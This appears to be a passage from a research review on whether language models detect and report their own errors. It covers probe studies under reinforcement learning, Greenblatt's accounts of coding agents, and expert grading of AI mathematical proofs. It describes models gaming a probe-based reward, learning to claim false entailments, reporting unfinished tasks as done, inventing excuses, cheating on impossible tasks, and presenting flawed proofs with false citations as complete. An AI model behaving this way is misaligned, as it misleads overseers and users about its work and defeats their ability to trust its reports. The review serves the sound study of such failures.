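*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, provides the most direct comparison of a correctness signal before and after outcome training. It covers one task, again Countdown, and mostly one very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a fine-tuned version of the model with 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised the accuracy of its first answers from 29% to 55%. The table shows the probe's AUROC at three kinds of position.

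| Position in the trace | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Confident phrases such as "this works" | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Random positions | 0.562 | 0.562 |

After training, the signal at the end of the trace became clearer, while the signal at confident phrases became slightly weaker. Differences in problem difficulty do not explain the first change, because the average AUROC within single problems also rose, from 0.882 to 0.927. But the probes were tested on different traces before and after training, and the trained model's mistakes may have been easier to tell from its correct answers.

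The small model often gave more than one answer. In 490 responses, its first answer was right and its last was wrong. A probe's estimate of the chance of a right answer averaged 0.86 just before the first answer and 0.15 just before the last. Yeung and Ramaswamy see this as evidence against hidden knowledge, because no sign of the earlier, correct answer remained. But the low score is also evidence of an internal error signal, since the activations indicated that the last answer was probably wrong. The model gave that answer anyway. The reward may have encouraged this, since a wrong answer in the right format received 0.1 and no answer received nothing.

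Using the probe to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But pushing the activations in the probe's direction had no clear effect on accuracy compared with pushing them in a random direction. This does not conflict with Lee and colleagues' result, because they changed the model's stated assessment of an attempt, not whether the attempt was right.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also used the probe's score as the reward. When they started from the outcome-trained model, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. When they started from the fine-tuned model, the score also rose to 0.99, and accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. In that second run, the model learned to write in an orderly style, with phrases such as "Let me analyze this step by step", which the probe associated with correct answers. In one response, it used the number 97 twice,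 which the rules forbid. So even if a probe detects errors well in ordinary traces, once a model is trained to raise its score, it can reward text that only looks correct.

Multiplying the probe's score by the result of a program that checked the answer prevented the collapse. *Right Makes Might*, by Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), also uses a program to check which answers are right. Its training method makes a model's activations just before the answer more alike across its correct attempts. With this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.2% accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems, compared with 52.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

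Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted errors in a model's reasoning so that the errors wouldn't become subtler as the model learned. They took school word problems that OLMo-2-1B had solved, changed a number or an operation in an early step, and let the model continue. They trained a new probe at each of 13 points during RLVR. For one kind of error, a number raised by 3, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a variation small enough to be chance. The other two kinds showed no clear trend either.

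This is evidence that continued outcome training neither weakened nor strengthened the signal. But the earliest version Bangera and Gupta tested had already been through 200 training steps, so they could have missed an earlier change. Training also raised the model's accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and a larger change in behaviour might have affected the signal more.

Tests of a different ability, recalling information from earlier in the prompt, show that a model's output can change separately from the information in its activations. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), one model's recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, while the accuracy of a probe on its activations showed no detectable trend. In a different model, most of the improvement in probe accuracy came from supervised fine-tuning, and preference training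 and RLVR added little.

### Signals that a model does not report

Retraining a probe after each stage shows only that the information is still available in some form. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used a stricter test. They trained a probe before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged afterwards. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model facts and rules, and asked whether a statement followed from them. The model earned a reward for saying that the statement did not follow only if it listed everything that did follow, and a program checked the list. If it said that the statement followed, it was rewarded without having to give a valid proof, even when the claim was false.

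The model's lists were correct 77% of the time before this training. If both answers had carried the same reward, an honest attempt would therefore have received, on average, 77% of the reward for falsely claiming that the statement followed. When the reward for honest answers was too low to make up for this difference, the model usually learned to claim that nearly every statement followed.

In ten models that had learned to do this, the old probe still separated true claims from false ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. However, reinforcement learning had shifted the probe's scores, so the original cutoff would have misclassified 55% to 98% of the statements that did not follow. The scores still contained the information needed to tell the statements apart. Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model was similar, in that adjusting the temperature largely repaired its calibration.

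This is the clearest evidence that a model can keep an internal signal but stop reporting it. But Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unchecked claims, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. The probe also measured whether a statement was true, not whether a step in the model's own reasoning had failed. Bangera and Gupta's result is closer to ordinary training and to reasoning errors, but a steady internal signal alone does not show that the model reported fewer errors.

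The explanation also fits some errors better than others. Nearly all the probes applied to a model's own traces were trained on labels based on the final answer, so they did not learn to detect flawed reasoning that reached a right answer. Sun and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had approved, and the activations in *Physics of Language Models* were usually consistent with the model's mistake. In such cases, the model may have no error signal to report.

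## Reports from research and mathematical use

Most of the experiments so far used problems that a program, another model or a paid judge could mark fairly quickly. People who use models for research give them work that can run for hours and has no answer key, so they come across failures that these experiments miss. But they tend to write about the cases they found striking, they have no control group, and they rarely know how the developer trained the model. Their reports can show that a kind of failure occurs and what it looks like, but not how common it is or whether training caused it.

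The reports also do not show whether a model that claims success on failed work missed the error or noticed it and did not mention it.

### Unfinished work reported as finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gave them large, difficult research and programming tasks and let them run unsupervised. They frequently skipped parts of a task, usually the trickier ones, and then reported that they had finished. He almost never saw a model report that it might have done something badly. The table gives four of his cases.

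| Task | What the model reported | What it said when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Set up new machines with an existing script | The task was done | The script had failed |
| Convert a program to asynchronous code | It had taken an "additive approach" that kept the old functions | It had not done the conversion |
| Build a dataset of questions that need several steps | A neatly formatted sample, with no problem mentioned | The questions gave away an intermediate answer |
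| Merge several attempts to raise a score | A description of the attempts | One of the attempts cheated |

Greenblatt takes such quick admissions as a sign that the models may have known about the failures at some level. This inference is most convincing in the case of the machines, because the script had printed its errors and the model only had to repeat them. Even then, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had noticed the failure when it wrote its report, because a model processes the whole conversation again, including the error messages, when it answers a new question.

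With the dataset, it is impossible to tell, because asking whether there are any issues tells the model to look for them, and it may not have looked before. Similarly, in Tsui's tests, adding the word "Wait" made models correct errors they otherwise left alone.

The programming case is somewhere in between. The model had written new versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new versions. The phrase "additive approach" is accurate but makes this sound like a design choice. The model evidently had the relevant fact, but it may not have recognised it as a failure to do what Greenblatt had asked.

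Direct questions can also produce false alarms. Greenblatt mentions that models sometimes take a request to look for issues as a hint that there is one, and that a model once kept asking him where the issue was when none existed. A fairer test would copy the conversation just before the model writes its report, ask about problems in the copy, and do the same with work that has no flaw. If the model reported problems equally often in flawed and flawless work, its admissions would be weak evidence of what it had noticed.

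Sometimes a model doesn't report a failure because it never ran the check that would have exposed it. Greenblatt found that the models tended not to test whether a finished program worked as a whole, even when he asked them to. Instead, they ran narrow tests that were very likely to pass. He suspects this happened because failed tests were associated with low rewards in training, but also because the models were bad at testing whole programs.

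One case looks more like a false statement than an oversight. Greenblatt set up a program that let the model stop only after it wrote a sentence stating that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through the entire checklist. The model sometimes wrote the sentence when this was clearly untrue. Since writing it was the only way to stop, the model may have treated the sentence as a command rather than a claim.

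### Why training might favour apparent success

Greenblatt expects the main cause to be reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. A grader that can't easily tell good work from work that only looks good will reward both equally, and the second is often easier to produce.

A small calculation shows how this depends on the grader. Suppose that a model's work has a flaw it cannot repair. Work that appears sound earns 1, work with a known flaw earns f, and the grader finds an unmentioned flaw with probability d. Admitting the flaw earns f. Saying nothing earns, on average,

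(1 − d) + d·f.

If f is 0.4 and the grader finds 30% of unmentioned flaws, silence earns 0.82 and admission earns 0.40. If the grader finds 90% of them, silence still earns 0.46. Admission pays better only if the grader also deducts a penalty h for hiding a flaw, where

h > (1 − d)(1 − f) / d.

A penalty of 0.07 is enough if the grader finds 90% of flaws, but if it finds 30%, the penalty would have to exceed 1.4, more than the full reward for good work.

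This supports the argument that hard-to-check tasks discourage models from admitting errors. But a model that never noticed the flaw would also fail to report it, and would get the same reward as one that noticed the flaw and didn't report it. The argument therefore explains misleading reports better than it explains a loss of the ability to notice errors, because noticing errors still increases reward when the model can fix them.

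Greenblatt's evidence for this cause is mostly that the problems were worst on large tasks that a program could not easily check. He expects them to be much rarer in ordinary programming with frequent human contact. This pattern fits the argument, and so does the earlier experiment in which models rewarded for approval learned to mislead their evaluators. But the tasks that are hardest to check are often the hardest to do, so a model would probably also make more mistakes on them that it can't recognise.

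Some of the early stopping may be due to limits on context, the amount of text a model can process at once, and have little to do with hiding failure. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, and Greenblatt suggests that running over the limit might have counted as failure in training. Opus 4.6 had a limit five times as large and left tasks badly incomplete much less often. Greenblatt attributes most of this improvement to the larger limit.

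Greenblatt calls the general tendency apparent-success-seeking. A competing explanation is that the models learned fixed habits, such as ending every task with a list of achievements, which were rewarded in training and now appear whether or not they serve any purpose. A model that oversells to win the user's approval should stop once it learns that this user checks everything and dislikes being misled, while a model that oversells out of habit would continue.

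His own experience is mixed. The models often stopped early despite strong instructions not to, which looks like habit. But when a reviewer pointed out missing work, they produced new excuses, including time limits that did not exist, which looks more like pursuit of a goal. Greenblatt thinks most of the behaviour comes from a jumble of learned tendencies rather than a deliberate plan, so the disagreement is narrower than his term suggests.

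The difference matters for self-monitoring because a model can announce success out of habit without any awareness of failure, but it can selectively skip the parts most likely to go wrong only if it tracks which parts those are. If Greenblatt is right that the models did this, some ability to anticipate their own errors had survived training. However, a model that ran out of room or ability would also leave the difficult parts undone.

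### Reviewers and developers' tests

Having a second copy of the model review the work helped. Greenblatt told reviewers not to trust the existing descriptions, and they gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work. But the descriptions sometimes led them to judge unsuccessful work a success, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. A confident claim of success seems to affect a reviewer much as a matching reference answer affected the physics checkers, which missed errors they could otherwise find.

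Greenblatt estimates that he resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another by using instructions and reviews tailored to each problem. He also noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project less well when the system doing the work had been using regular reviews to decide what to do next. The frozen checkers in the training experiments similarly became less reliable as the solver improved, although in Greenblatt's case the model's weights did not change.

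Developers' published tests give a more favourable impression. In the system card describing its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic called it the company's best-aligned model on essentially every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt had not used the model, but he points out that it cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. This figure doesn't measure whether the model disclosed its cheating, so it can't show how many known failures go unreported.

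Greenblatt also doubts that a fixed set of tests can track the problem. Misleading reports were most common near the limit of what a model could do, and that limit moves as models improve. A newer model may do better on the old tests only because they have become easy for it. In April 2026 he thought it about 70% likely that misleading reporting would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks that were as hard for the new models as the earlier tasks had been for the old ones. He expected something similar to persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

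### Research proofs judged by experts

In mathematics, experts can usually tell whether a claimed success is real. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten problems from their own research. They had solved all ten but kept the solutions off the internet so that no model could have learned them. They set no formal grading scheme for this first batch. According to *Scientific American*, AI systems gave confident proofs for all ten problems in the team's own tests, but only two were correct, and one of those was nearly identical to an existing proof.

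Other people then tried the problems with many systems. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models solved perhaps eight problems between them and produced thousands of pages of "garbage". Typical faults were overstating a published result and burying a crucial mistake in a long calculation. Litt calls the models "not very honest", but readers cannot tell from the text of a wrong proof whether the model had noticed its mistake.

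The second batch provides much better evidence. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten new problems and had at least two specialists judge each of the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The last two columns of the table count failed proofs that, according to the editors' summaries, included a statement that they were incomplete.

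| System | Passed | Failed | Clear admission | Partial admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (mainly GPT-5.5 Pro) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| UCLA Moonshot (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, single prompt | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Momus (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 22 | 4 | 2 |

The summaries mention no admission for 16 of the 22 failed proofs. The true number of proofs without an admission may be lower, because the referees were assessing correctness, novelty and exposition and may not have mentioned every caveat. But the model may not have written all of Momus's admissions, since its developers reported technical faults that led the controlling program to insert disclaimers. The failure rate is a poor guide to how often models fail at mathematics in general, because the organisers chose problems that several models had failed in preliminary tests.

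When a system fails, giving no proof would be more useful than giving a wrong one, but a missing proof isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. *RMA* (2026) notes that Aletheia, an AI system for mathematics, has no released solution for four of the first ten problems. In the second batch, ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem only because of repeated server errors.

### Gaps at the hardest step

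The referees repeatedly found that the systems proved routine parts in great detail and passed over the most difficult steps. A proof would state that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cite a paper that didn't contain the claim. Such a proof can look correct, and most of it can be sound. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected 13 of the flawed proofs to test automatic checkers. They contained 24 marked errors, about two each.

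One problem asks about non-negative weights w₁, …, w_m that add up to 1, and independent variables v₁, …, v_m that each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the values of p for which

Pr[w₁v₁ + … + w_m v_m ≥ p] ≥ p

always holds. It fails for p = 0.6, for example. With two weights of ½, the sum reaches 0.6 only if both variables equal 1, which has a probability of just 0.36. The difficult range is p ≤ 1/3. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that the full range might be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

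ProofCouncil proved the inequality for two families of values, p = 1/k and p = 2/k with k at least 6, and its proof passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro tried to prove it for the whole range from 0 to 1/3 using two lemmas, but the referees rejected the proof because neither lemma appears in the sources it cited. Even a slightly weaker version of one lemma would imply a form of another open conjecture. The UCLA system relied on a similar pair of lemmas, and the referees found a counterexample to one of them. Both systems used the same underlying model, so another copy of that model might well have accepted the same lemmas.

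On two other problems, systems based on GPT-5.5 Pro differed in whether they admitted a gap. One problem concerned maps between four-dimensional boxes. ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and deduced the result in a few easy steps. The paper contains no such theorem. Checking the deduction would not have exposed this error, because it was in the citation.

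The other problem was whether a certain random process can have more than one stable long-run distribution. The UCLA system listed conditions that would rule this out and stated that it had not proved any of them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its argument as a complete proof. It identified the property on which the argument depends as the "key point", but then cited a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. It had located the difficulty, but the proof doesn't show whether it had detected that the citation didn't resolve it.

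The instructions may explain much of this contrast. ChatGPT's prompt told it to work very hard and "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which left no acceptable way to report a gap. The other two systems called the model many times through a program that organised the work. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a cost of about $350 per problem for its system, compared with $12 for the single prompt. The ProofCouncil system solved six of the nine problems that both systems answered, while the single prompt solved four. Despite the extra work, ProofCouncil still presented an unproved claim as a known fact on a problem about matroids, and cited two sources that did not establish it.

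Abouzaid and colleagues published the systems' logs along with the proofs, which could help distinguish errors the systems missed from errors they noticed but didn't mention in the proof. If a log contains doubts about a step described as standard in the final proof, the system noticed a problem and left it out. The absence of such doubts is weaker evidence that the system missed the gap, since it might have registered the gap only in its activations.
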